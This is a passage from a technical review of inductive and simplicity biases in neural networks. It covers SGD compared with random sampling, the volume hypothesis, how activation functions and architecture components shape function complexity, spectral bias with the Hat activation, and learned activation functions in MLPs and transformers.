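P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩

The average is over the five functions of complexity K closest to the target. It depends only on the data, while P(K) depends only on the network. The average peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak gets sharper as m grows. Multiplying the average by the nearly flat P(K) of the σ_w = 1 network leaves the peak roughly where it was. Multiplying it by the steep P(K) of the σ_w = 8 network shifts probability toward functions more complex than the target.

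Mingard and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of 1,000 training runs for three targets and several training set sizes. The predictions matched the main trends for both values of σ_w. Using only the closest function, or averaging over the closest 50, made little difference.

The formula does not include the optimizer, yet it works at both scales, which is good evidence that the prior causes most of the difference in error. But the test is coarse, because it compares distributions over complexity rather than over individual functions, and because the researchers assume without proof that a few functions can represent a whole level of complexity.

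They also trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The error increased with both σ_w and depth, each of which pushes the network further into the chaotic regime. When they gave 25 or 50 percent of the MNIST training images random labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of small weights shrank, as it had for Boolean functions. They could not calculate the data-dependent factor for images, so they had no prediction to compare with these results.

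They also could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1, so their experiments show the effect of weakening a typical network's bias but not of strengthening it.

### SGD and random sampling with 10,000 images

The prediction depends on SGD finding each function about as often as random sampling would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this for individual functions. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times and counted how often it produced each function, defined as the network's answers on 100 test images. There were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

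A randomly sampled network would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers used the infinite-width limit for the other half of the comparison. In that limit, the network's outputs are jointly normal, so standard formulas give their distribution once the outputs on the training images are fixed near the correct labels, coded as −1 and +1. They drew a million functions from this distribution.

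SGD and random sampling agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both, and the two probabilities of each function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling. The agreement tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. The two probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing, and reasonably correlated for a recurrent network that classified movie reviews.

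The researchers also trained networks with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, for another 64 passes through the data after the networks had fit all the examples. The correlation remained, and the average error was 1.53 percent.

The agreement was much weaker when 20 percent of the training labels were randomized. The average error was then 13.4 percent for the trained networks and 5.8 percent for random sampling. Functions that both methods found accounted for 99 percent of the random samples but only 24 percent of the trained networks.

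Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD follows the prior when some functions occupy a vastly larger volume of weight settings than others. Such functions are easy to reach from most starting points, whatever path the optimizer takes. Randomized labels reduce these differences in volume, so details of the optimizer matter more.

Even with clean labels, the optimizer affects the error. With Adam, another variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because both errors are tiny compared with the 50 percent of an unbiased learner, but the error still more than doubled without any change in the prior.

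### Guess and check on 2 to 32 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by drawing random networks until one classified every training image correctly, a method they call guess and check. This is practical only for tiny training sets. Coin tosses would label 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 images about once in 4 billion.

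The study used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with over 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The study reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's and proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that weight settings that fit the training data and generalize well occupy a much larger volume than those that fit it but don't generalize well.

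However, they compared networks with similar training losses. The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from confident, correct answers, so it can vary among networks that classify every training image correctly. In their slides on *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most of the guessed networks have higher losses. A random draw from the weight settings that fit the data would mostly produce these higher-loss networks, so the unmatched comparison is the relevant one for the prior.

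Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced much of the apparent agreement between SGD and guess and check to the initialization. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNet networks that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With a standard initialization scale, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 percent, while that of guess and check barely changed.

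Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and SGD effectively stops. With smaller weights, SGD continues to move the decision boundary away from the training images. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted every training image, and training improved test accuracy in almost all cases.

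Their result also matters for the tanh experiments because it shows that initialization scale can affect generalization without changing the prior. The networks in the LeNet experiment used ReLU, so rescaling each layer's weights leaves P(f) unchanged, yet the accuracy of SGD rose by almost 13 percentage points. For the Boolean targets, the predictions of Mingard, Rees and colleagues suggest that such an effect is unlikely to explain most of the difference between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. They had no such predictions for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the higher error at large σ_w could come from the prior, the way training proceeds, or both.

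Peleg and Hein also varied width and depth in LeNet, fully connected networks and small ResNets (convolutional networks with connections that skip layers), with at most 32 training images. Wider networks generalized better after SGD, but the accuracy of guess and check stayed roughly the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Greater depth reduced the accuracy of guess and check, and either reduced the accuracy of SGD or left it unchanged. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, but only for training sets this small.

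### How the gap changes with more data

SGD and random sampling agreed closely when there were 10,000 training images but not when there were 16. The size of the training set may be one reason, but the studies also used different criteria for fitting the data. Guess and check accepts any network that classifies the training images correctly, however narrowly. The infinite-width calculation requires outputs close to −1 or +1. This excludes many networks that barely separate the classes, which could make random sampling look better.

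*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* tested the effect of data size with a single method. Its networks have one or two convolutional layers, 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each −1 or +1, and ten output classes. For each level of test accuracy, the researchers estimated how many weight settings reach that level and fit all the training images. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight settings that steers away from accuracy levels it has visited often. The steering needed to visit all levels equally shows how many settings each level contains. Some calculations took more than three weeks.

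The table gives the smallest network's test accuracy on MNIST, in percent. For random sampling, it is the accuracy with the largest number of fitting weight settings. Full gradient descent uses all the training images at every step, and SGD uses small batches.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
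| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

Twelve such comparisons covered three architectures, two image collections and both forms of gradient training. The advantage of gradient training shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew slightly or moderately in four. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points.

The gap in accuracy can shrink without the methods becoming more alike, because both are approaching 100 percent. In the table, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rises for the other two architectures on MNIST. It falls for SGD in the table, from 1.6 to 1.4, and for full gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The evidence for convergence is mixed, and it comes from networks with two-valued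 weights, which few practitioners use.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* also describes a study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who estimated similar distributions for continuous weights and larger training sets. In many of their models, typical weight settings with low training loss generalized as well as or better than those found by carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

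Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a theoretical reason why random sampling needs a certain amount of data. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the target almost exactly, they prove that the error is, with high probability, at most about

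wdWD/n

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The larger network can contain the smaller one in many ways. Each of its layers has about W² weights, but only the roughly wW weights that feed the smaller network's units need particular values, and the rest are nearly free. Functions that a small network can compute therefore occupy a relatively large volume.

The bound depends on wdWD rather than on the full number of weights, which is about W²D. For W = 100, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 2, wdWD is 10,000. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound therefore gives no guarantee until there are more than 10,000 training examples, while the sampling experiments used 16 or 600 images.

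## Network components compared without any training

Teney and colleagues compared many components in untrained networks, using real-valued inputs instead of bits. They conclude that every architecture favors functions of a particular level of complexity, and that common designs favor low complexity because of a few popular components.

### Scoring a random network on a grid

Each network takes two numbers between −1 and 1 and returns one number. The researchers drew the weights uniformly from the range given earlier, with its scale factor α, and the biases uniformly from −1 to 1. They evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs, and the 4,096 outputs can be displayed as a grayscale image.

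They gave each function three scores. The first is the average Fourier frequency described earlier,

C = Σ |f̃(k)| ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|

where f̃(k) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k. A wave of frequency 2 with coefficient 3, added to a wave of frequency 10 with coefficient 1, scores (3 × 2 + 1 × 10)/4 = 4. The second score uses polynomials (the Chebyshev polynomials) in place of waves, and their order in place of frequency. For the third, the researchers rounded the outputs to ten levels, read the grid column by column, and counted the entries in the dictionary that LZ compression builds.

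The three scores were closely correlated, and other weight distributions gave similar results. The researchers rescaled each score so that the observed values run from 0 to 1. The scores can therefore rank architectures, but their absolute values have no meaning.

### Activation functions

Virtually all the random ReLU networks scored low, whatever their depth or weight scale. They can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which random draws almost never produce. The weight scale has little effect for the same reason as in the Boolean networks. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so larger weights mostly rescale the network's output, and none of the scores depends on the output's size.

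Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, Swish and SELU, also gave low complexity, though it rose slightly with depth and weight scale. With tanh, sine and Gaussian (e^(−x²/2)) activations, complexity rose steeply with both. Teney and colleagues attribute the effect of scale to the fact that, unlike with ReLU, multiplying the input of these functions by a positive factor does not multiply the output by the same factor. This does not explain why scale matters so much more for sine than for GELU.

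The correlation map from the theory of wide networks helps here. Suppose that the inputs to the activation function φ have standard deviation a, and ignore the biases. For two nearly identical network inputs, the slope of the map is then

χ = a² E[φ′(az)²] / E[φ(az)²]

where z is a standard normal variable. As before, nearby inputs move apart if χ is above 1 and become more alike if it is below 1. *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* connects this slope to frequency, for inputs on a sphere and layers scaled to unit variance. As the number of layers L grows, the average squared frequency of a random network grows like χ^L if χ is above 1, stays bounded if χ equals 1, and shrinks toward zero if χ is below 1.

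The table gives χ for three values of a. The last column gives the correlation between two initially uncorrelated inputs after one layer.

| Activation | χ at a = 1 | χ at a = 2 | χ at a = 4 | Correlation of unrelated inputs after one layer, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| GELU | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| Tanh | 1.18 | 1.61 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Sine | 1.31 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 0 |
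| Gaussian | 0.33 | 1.78 | 7.76 | 0.87 |

GELU is nearly a straight line for small inputs and nearly identical to ReLU for large ones, so its slope stays between 1 and 1.08 at every scale. Sine has a slope of about a² once a is 2 or more, because larger weights produce more oscillations over the same range of inputs. *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* lists GELU among the functions with a slope below 1, but its definition gives 1.07. The corrected value fits the slight rise with depth that Teney and colleagues observed.

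In the same paper's simulations, 99 percent of the variance in tanh networks with one hidden layer lay at frequencies up to 3. That limit rose to 15 with 20 layers, 135 with 40, and more than 1,537 with 80, while for ReLU networks it never exceeded 4.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that many of the weights in their comparison are larger than those engineers normally start with. They argue that the results still matter in practice, because large activations during training would have the same effect as large weights.

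### Width, normalization, residual connections and gates

The number of units per layer made no difference to the complexity of the functions that networks typically compute with random weights. Each layer's effect on the next is an average over its units, and adding units hardly changes an average. Extra width does increase what a network can learn to represent.

Layer normalization, a standard part of modern networks, rescales the inputs to a layer's activation functions. It subtracts their mean across the layer's units and divides by their standard deviation:

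x → φ((x − mean(x))/std(x))

Layer normalization divides its inputs by their standard deviation, so if larger weights double all the inputs, the standard deviation also doubles and the factor cancels. Adding layer normalization therefore almost eliminated the effect of weight scale for every activation function. In the table, this corresponds to holding a at 1, where tanh has a slope of 1.18, so layer normalization alone should not stop complexity from rising with depth. Most versions also multiply the normalized values by a trainable number, which Teney and colleagues interpret as a way for training to adjust the complexity the network is biased toward.

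Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which in this experiment meant replacing φ(x) with x + φ(x). Complexity fell to some of the lowest levels observed, for all activation functions and depths. The researchers attribute this to signals being able to bypass the stack of nonlinear functions. For example, tanh never exceeds 1, so a unit with an input of 10 passes on about 11, nearly all of which is the unchanged input.

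Multiplicative gates had the opposite effect. A gated layer computes

φ(Wx + b) × σ(W′x + b′)

where the logistic function σ gives each unit a multiplier between 0 and 1. Complexity increased clearly with depth and weight scale, even with ReLU. A trigonometric identity suggests why:

sin(px) sin(qx) = ½cos((p − q)x) − ½cos((p + q)x)

Multiplying waves of frequencies p and q produces a wave of frequency p + q, and repeating this over several layers builds up high frequencies. Large weights also make σ act almost like an on/off switch, which makes the output jump.

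### A network without a frequency preference

Teney and colleagues also built a network that does not favor any frequency. It has one hidden layer of sine units and computes

f(x) = Σ a_k sin(πk·x + θ_k)

The input weights k are fixed and cover every frequency the grid can resolve, one per unit. Only the coefficients a_k and phases θ_k are random or trainable. All coefficients come from the same distribution, so every frequency is equally strong on average and the functions look like white noise. Changing the scale of the coefficients only rescales the output, so complexity is high at any scale. The erf networks described earlier reach a similar state on bits, but only after many layers.

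To test generalization, the researchers trained the network on 40 percent of the pixels of a 64 × 64 photograph, with a pixel's coordinates as the input and its brightness as the target. The network fitted the training pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked essentially random. The construction implies this result, because when all frequencies are equally strong, the outputs at different grid points are almost independent. The training pixels therefore carry almost no information about their neighbors.

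The result shows that gradient descent alone does not supply a missing preference for smoothness. Teney and colleagues also report that guess and check, the random search of Chiang and colleagues, stops finding networks that generalize when this network replaces the standard one. However, nobody would use such an extreme network in practice. Its failure shows that a network needs some preference among functions, but not that a preference for low frequencies is best or fully explains why ordinary networks generalize. The paper later trains networks on targets for which a strong simplicity bias is a disadvantage.

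### What a single score misses

Each activation function produces its own kind of pattern in the grayscale images, and the scores do not capture these differences. Teney and colleagues conclude that a single number cannot fully describe an architecture's inductive biases.

An average can also hide the shape of a distribution. The function with waves of frequencies 2 and 10 scores 4, the same as a single wave of frequency 4. The researchers checked their random networks and found that the frequencies always formed a single peak, so the average is a reasonable summary.

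Variance-based measures of complexity miss some detail in deep ReLU networks. Although these networks are almost constant, *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* proves that their slopes do not vanish. It attributes this to narrow spikes that appear at higher and higher frequencies. The spikes account for a tiny share of the variance, so they barely affect the score. A random ReLU network with a low score is therefore smooth almost everywhere, but it can still change abruptly in a few places.

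A more serious limitation is the number of inputs. A grid with 64 points per input has 4,096 points for two inputs but about 10^18 for ten, so the researchers used the Fourier and polynomial scores only on networks with two inputs. Networks that process images have thousands. The component results come from small networks and may not hold in large ones.

### Untrained language models

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, provides a test on a larger architecture. It is a transformer, which processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the sequence, and a small multi-layer perceptron. Both have residual connections and layer normalization. The model predicts the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

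Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, had already looked for simplicity bias in untrained GPT-2 models. They generated a million sequences of ten binary tokens, with new random weights for each. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences were exponentially more likely than complex ones. An untrained model could also predict the next element of a sequence better than chance if the sequence was simple.

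The effect was much smaller for sequences of 100 tokens. The average complexity was 98.00 for the smallest untrained model and 98.36 for coin tosses. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it is still small. The average would fall by the same amount if one sequence in 270 were constant and the rest were random. Trained GPT-2 models averaged between 46 and 61, so most of their bias toward repetition came from training.

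To find which components cause the effect, Teney and colleagues drew new random weights for each sequence, started with one random token, and generated 100 more by always taking the most likely next token. They averaged the LZ complexity of 1,000 sequences for each variant of the model. If the model's predictions depend little on the preceding tokens, the sequence repeats one token or a short pattern, and its LZ complexity is low. Always taking the most likely token also magnifies small differences in probability, because a token that is only slightly more likely than the others is chosen every time.

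The standard model, with 12 blocks and GELU, produced relatively simple sequences. ReLU made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine made them more complex. Gaussian activations produced simple sequences at first, but their complexity rose above most of the others as the researchers increased the scaling factor in the layer normalizations. Greater depth magnified the differences between variants. These results resemble those for small networks, except for bends in the curves for SELU, tanh and sine. The researchers could not explain the bends but suggested a link to negative outputs, which these three functions produce most.

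A later study of a related effect may explain much of this pattern. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained models and recorded the most likely next token. In a GPT-2 variant with 1.2 billion weights, one token out of about 50,000 was the most likely for up to 10.2 percent of the sequences. The favored token depended on the random weights.

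They attribute this preference to activation functions with asymmetric outputs. GELU's output is positive on average, so each perceptron layer shifts all token representations in a shared direction, and attention strengthens the effect by averaging over positions. The representations become more alike, which makes the predictions more alike too.

This push, listed in the last column of the earlier table, is 0.32 for ReLU and 0.19 for GELU, but zero for tanh and sine. It is also zero for SELU, whose designers chose its constants to give an average output of zero for inputs of standard size. Tanh, sine and SELU are the same three functions that made GPT-2's sequences more complex. For the Gaussian activation, the push falls from 0.87 at a = 1 to 0.44 at a = 3, which fits the low start and later rise. This account remains a conjecture, since neither study tested it on the sequences of Teney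 and colleagues.

The preference may also be specific to older designs, although Li and colleagues describe it as robust across architectures. In a small version of LLaMA-2, a newer language model, the most common token came first for only 0.06 to 0.09 percent of the sequences, compared with about 0.04 percent for a uniform draw of the same size. LLaMA-2 multiplies the output of its activation function by a second signal that is negative as often as positive, so the average output is zero. This probably explains the difference.

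### Choosing components by their score

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, applied these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, for example to control a simulated body. Larger networks often perform worse in this field, and the researchers suspected that too weak a simplicity bias was the reason. The functions that different architectures learn are difficult to compare because the training data change with the network's behavior, so they measured complexity at initialization instead. Their simplicity score is the average of 1/C over 100 random networks, where C is the Fourier score of Teney and colleagues, calculated on a grid of 90,000 points with inputs from −100 to 100.

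The SimBa architecture combines residual connections, layer normalization, and a step that standardizes each input using its running mean and variance. The first two raised the simplicity score of a plain multi-layer perceptron. On difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, residual connections alone increased the average total reward by 50 points, layer normalization alone by 150, and the full design by 550. The plain network got worse as it grew from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, while SimBa kept improving.

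These results show that the design works, but they are weaker evidence that simplicity bias is the reason. Residual connections and layer normalization also make training more stable, and the experiments do not separate this effect from that of simplicity bias. Across 12 architectures of equal size, the correlation between simplicity score and average reward was 0.54. With so few architectures, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Nine of the 12 are SimBa or variants of it, so they are not independent tests.

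Standardizing the inputs is a clear exception to the pattern, because removing this step raised the simplicity score but reduced performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score doesn't reflect the benefit of standardizing because the grid spreads inputs evenly, whereas inputs in a real task vary unevenly and change over time. Among architectures that include the step, the correlation rises to 0.79.

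Comparing untrained networks also assumes that their differences survive training, which depends on the optimizer. In an experiment from *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, changing the initialization scale of a small image classifier shifted its test accuracy by up to 26.5 percentage points after training with SGD at a low learning rate, but by only 4.3 points with Adam. Training can change the scale of the weights but leaves components such as residual connections in place, so an initialization score may predict the effect of adding residual connections better than the effect of starting with larger weights.

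## Trained networks with other activation functions

An activation function can change how quickly a network learns each part of its target, and which of the many functions that fit the training data it ends up computing. The theory is clearest for learning speed. Hong, Siegel and colleagues developed this theory for ReLU in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, and used it to choose an activation function that should have no spectral bias.

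### Why ReLU networks learn low frequencies first

The theory concerns a network with a single input x between 0 and 1 and n hidden units,

f(x) = Σ a_i φ(x − i/n)

Training adjusts only the output weights a_i. With ReLU as φ, unit i contributes nothing up to i/n and a straight line after it. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear, and its slope changes by a_i at i/n.

When the loss is the average squared error, gradient descent reduces n separate patterns of error, each at its own rate. The patterns come from the eigenvectors of the matrix

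M_ij = ∫ φ(x − i/n) φ(x − j/n) dx

Each training step multiplies the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − λ/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Patterns with small eigenvalues therefore take many steps to learn.

A pattern's eigenvalue equals the average of its squared values divided by the sum of the squared output weights that produce it, so patterns that need large weights are learned slowly. On a smooth arch of height 1, the slope changes only slightly from one segment to the next, so the weights are around 1/n. A zigzag that alternates between −1 and 1 at neighboring grid points has slopes of 2n and −2n, so it needs weights of about 4n. The ratio of the weights grows as n², and the ratio of the eigenvalues as n⁴.

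The kth-largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/k⁴, so doubling a pattern's frequency makes it take about 16 times as long to learn. (The paper's theorem gives the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the jth-smallest as n⁴/j⁴, which is right only at the two ends of the range. The proof in the appendix supports the 1/k⁴ scaling.) With 100 units, the largest eigenvalue is about 400 million times the smallest, and gradient descent needs about 270 million steps to halve the highest-frequency part of the error. The ratio grows with width, and Hong and colleagues saw a stronger spectral bias when they widened a ReLU network from 500 to 8,000 units.

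### The Hat function

The remedy comes from engineering, where the finite element method builds functions out of small triangular bumps. The Hat function is such a bump. It rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at an input of 2, and is zero everywhere else. Three ReLUs produce it:

Hat(p) = ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − 1) + ReLU(p − 2)

With narrow hats centered on the grid points, the network can compute the same chains of segments as before. But each output weight now sets the function's height at one grid point instead of a change in slope, so a zigzag needs no larger weights than a smooth curve of the same height. Hong and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues then differ by at most a factor of 6 at any width, so every pattern in the error shrinks by at least half every four steps. The ReLU network's spectral bias therefore comes from how its weights encode functions,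 not from which functions it can represent.

All the weights were trained in these experiments. In one, networks with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units were trained on a sum of three sine waves. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the waves in order of frequency, but the Hat network did not. In another, six-layer networks were trained on ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The ReLU network's loss was still about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes through the data, while the Hat networks' loss reached 10⁻²² after 800 passes.

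These comparisons also changed the learning rate or the initialization scale. In the three-wave experiment, the standard deviation of the initial weights was 0.8 for Hat and 0.1 for ReLU. Hat and ReLU are identical for inputs below 1, and at a scale of 0.1 almost no unit would have received a larger input, so the Hat network would have started out as a ReLU network. Removing the bias thus takes both the Hat shape and initial weights large enough for inputs to reach its peak. When the researchers fitted a grayscale image with the same initialization scale and initial learning rate for both networks, the Hat network still captured fine detail that the ReLU network blurred.

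Initialization scale probably also explains why Hong and colleagues found a clear spectral bias in a sine network, while *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance* (2026) found very little. A sine unit with input weight w oscillates at frequency w. Hong and colleagues drew their weights with a standard deviation of 0.8. The highest frequency in their target was 5, more than six standard deviations from the mean, so almost certainly none of the 8,000 units started near it.

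ReLU's ranking depends on weight scale in the same way. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes ReLU's kink as weakening the spectral bias, but ReLU networks were the simplest in the comparison of untrained networks. With small weights, smooth functions such as tanh bend only gently and produce few high frequencies, while ReLU's kink always produces some. With large weights, tanh approaches a step function, which contains more high frequencies than a kink.

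Depth has opposite effects before and during training. Extra layers make random ReLU networks closer to constant functions, but *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance* found that they reduced the spectral bias of ReLU networks during training. In networks with four and six layers, the error at every frequency fell to about 10⁻² within 2,000 steps, while a shallow network learned the lowest frequency much faster than the highest.

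*Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (Dolean, 2026) shows that spectral bias also depends on the loss function. Dolean multiplies each ReLU by a hat-shaped window, so it acts on only a small part of the input range. With squared error, this reduced the ratio of the fastest to the slowest learning rate from 190,000 to 4.5 at equal model size. With a loss that engineers use to solve differential equations, which depends on the function's slope, the ratio still grew with the square of the model's size, and the network learned high frequencies first.

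### From learning speed to the final function

If training stops early, the speed at which a network learns different frequencies affects the result. Hong and colleagues added a higher-frequency wave to a smooth target as noise. The ReLU network's error on the clean target dipped early in training, when the network had learned the smooth part but not yet the noise. The higher the frequency of the noise, the later the network fitted it. The Hat network's error followed nearly the same curve at every noise frequency, so early stopping would not have filtered out higher-frequency noise any better than lower-frequency noise.

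The activation function can also affect networks that train to completion. In *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2025) study wide networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights change. If these weights start at zero, training converges to the function that fits the data with the smallest total penalty, and the activation function determines how the penalty rises with frequency. For ReLU with one input and evenly spread units, the penalty is the function's squared second derivative, which grows as k⁴ for a wave of frequency k. The factor that delays high frequencies during training therefore also keeps them out of the final function wherever more than one function fits the data.

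### Targets that are too complex for ReLU

If ReLU networks interpolate between training examples with simple functions, they should do badly on targets that vary quickly. Teney and colleagues tested this in *Neural Redshift*. The input is a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether their sum modulo M is at most M/2. The label repeats each time the sum grows by M, so a smaller M gives a higher frequency. They trained four-layer networks with 128 units per layer for M = 10, 7 and 4.

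ReLU networks generalized only for M = 10. On the other two versions, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones.

For the other activation functions, the researchers added a prefactor α, which multiplies the input of every activation function:

x → φ(α(Wx + b))

A larger α raises the complexity of untrained tanh, sine and Gaussian networks, as larger weights do. With a well-chosen α, some of these networks generalized on all three versions. For Gaussian networks, the best α increased as M fell, which suggests that a weaker simplicity bias works better for more complex targets. But networks with some activation functions did not generalize at any α, so a suitable level of complexity was not enough for generalization.

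In a further experiment, the network could predict the label from either a simple feature or a complex one. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a column of uniform gray, which the researchers call its color. The label was a number that rose with both the digit and the color, but 3 percent of the training images had a random color. At test time, only one of the two features still predicted the label.

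Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks relied on the color when α was small. They predicted best from the digit at an intermediate α and got worse at larger values, most sharply with sine. The score was one minus the average absolute error. Teney and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but always guessing the midpoint would score about 0.72, so a score somewhat above 0.5 is no evidence that a network used a feature.

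### Learning the activation function from data

Choosing among a few known activation functions covers only a small part of the possibilities. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead learned a new function for each dataset. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5 and joined the points with straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or periodic.

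The procedure has two loops. The inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the activation function fixed. The outer loop adjusts the heights to reduce the trained network's loss on held-out data, then starts again with new weights and a new split of the data. Finally, the researchers freeze the activation function and use it to train networks in the ordinary way.

On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a function much like GELU. When it started from zero, it found wavelets, which are short bursts of oscillation that look nothing like ReLU but performed about as well.

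The gains were larger when the network had to output the class as a single number, such as the value assigned to 7 for a picture of a 7. The researchers rounded this output to the nearest class. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of networks with four hidden layers.

| Images | ReLU | Activation learned on the same images | Activations learned on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7 | 79.7 | 57.6 to 64.3 |
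| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.0 to 74.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9 | 54.1 | 39.7 to 41.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 18.2 to 23.7 |

Only four of the 12 borrowed activation functions beat ReLU, three of them on CIFAR-10, although Teney and colleagues see positive transfer in these results. On MNIST, the borrowed functions did at least 12 percentage points worse. Most of these functions therefore suit one dataset and do not correct a general weakness of ReLU in regression.

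On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks usually did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many simple if-then rules. Tanh networks with a tuned prefactor and networks with a learned activation function did about as well as the trees. Networks with a separate learned function for each input column did best and sometimes beat the trees. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and on some, simple functions and ReLU did well.

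The researchers also joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that either half predicted the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The network relied more on the photograph with an activation function learned for that purpose, but learning the function required held-out data in which only the photograph was informative. With enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit.

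The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, which each apply an operation such as modular addition to two symbols. On addition modulo 27, ReLU networks showed grokking, fitting the training data long before they generalized. Networks with a learned activation function converged about ten times faster. A single function learned on all 22 tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLU. Functions learned on one task averaged 54.0 percent across all 22, so most of the benefit did transfer between these tasks.

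### Learned nonlinearities in transformers

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, from the same group, extends the method to small GPT-2-style transformers. It replaces both GELU and softmax, the function that turns similarity scores into attention weights, with learned curves made of straight pieces. Running two loops would take too much computation, so the network's weights and the curves train at the same time, on different parts of the data. Several networks with different starting weights share the curves, which prevents the curves from adapting to one network. The researchers then freeze the curves and train new networks from scratch.

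The new designs converged two to three times faster on adding four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic modulo 7. Their results also varied less between random starts. Most of the benefit came from replacing GELU, and softmax was hard to improve on.

These designs rarely transferred between algorithmic tasks, and many did worse than the standard transformer when used on a different task. The main exceptions were closely related pairs, such as addition with the digits written forward and backward. The contrast with the earlier 22 tasks may arise because those all combined two symbols, while the transformer tasks ranged from addition to matching parentheses and finding an item in a list.

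On English text and computer code, the gains were small but transferred between datasets. On FineWeb, a collection of web text, the researchers learned a curve with a two-layer model and reused it in larger ones. In a 12-layer model, it gave a validation loss of 3.68, compared with 3.72 for both GELU and ReLU. Removing the activation function from the perceptron layers raised the loss to 3.89, so the learned curve's improvement over GELU was about a quarter of GELU's improvement over no activation function. On the smaller language datasets, the advantage was greatest early in training and then shrank.

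### A changed bias, easier training or a better fit

An activation function could improve accuracy by changing the simplicity bias, by making the training data easier to fit, or by happening to suit the structure of one task, so better accuracy alone does not show that the bias changed.

The ReLU networks that failed on modular sums fitted the training data perfectly, so difficulty in training cannot explain their failures. *Neural Redshift* isolates the bias more clearly in another experiment, which trained networks on only the pixels at the peaks and troughs of an image of two overlapping waves. Many different functions fit those pixels. ReLU networks filled the gaps with low frequencies, while sine networks filled them with high ones.

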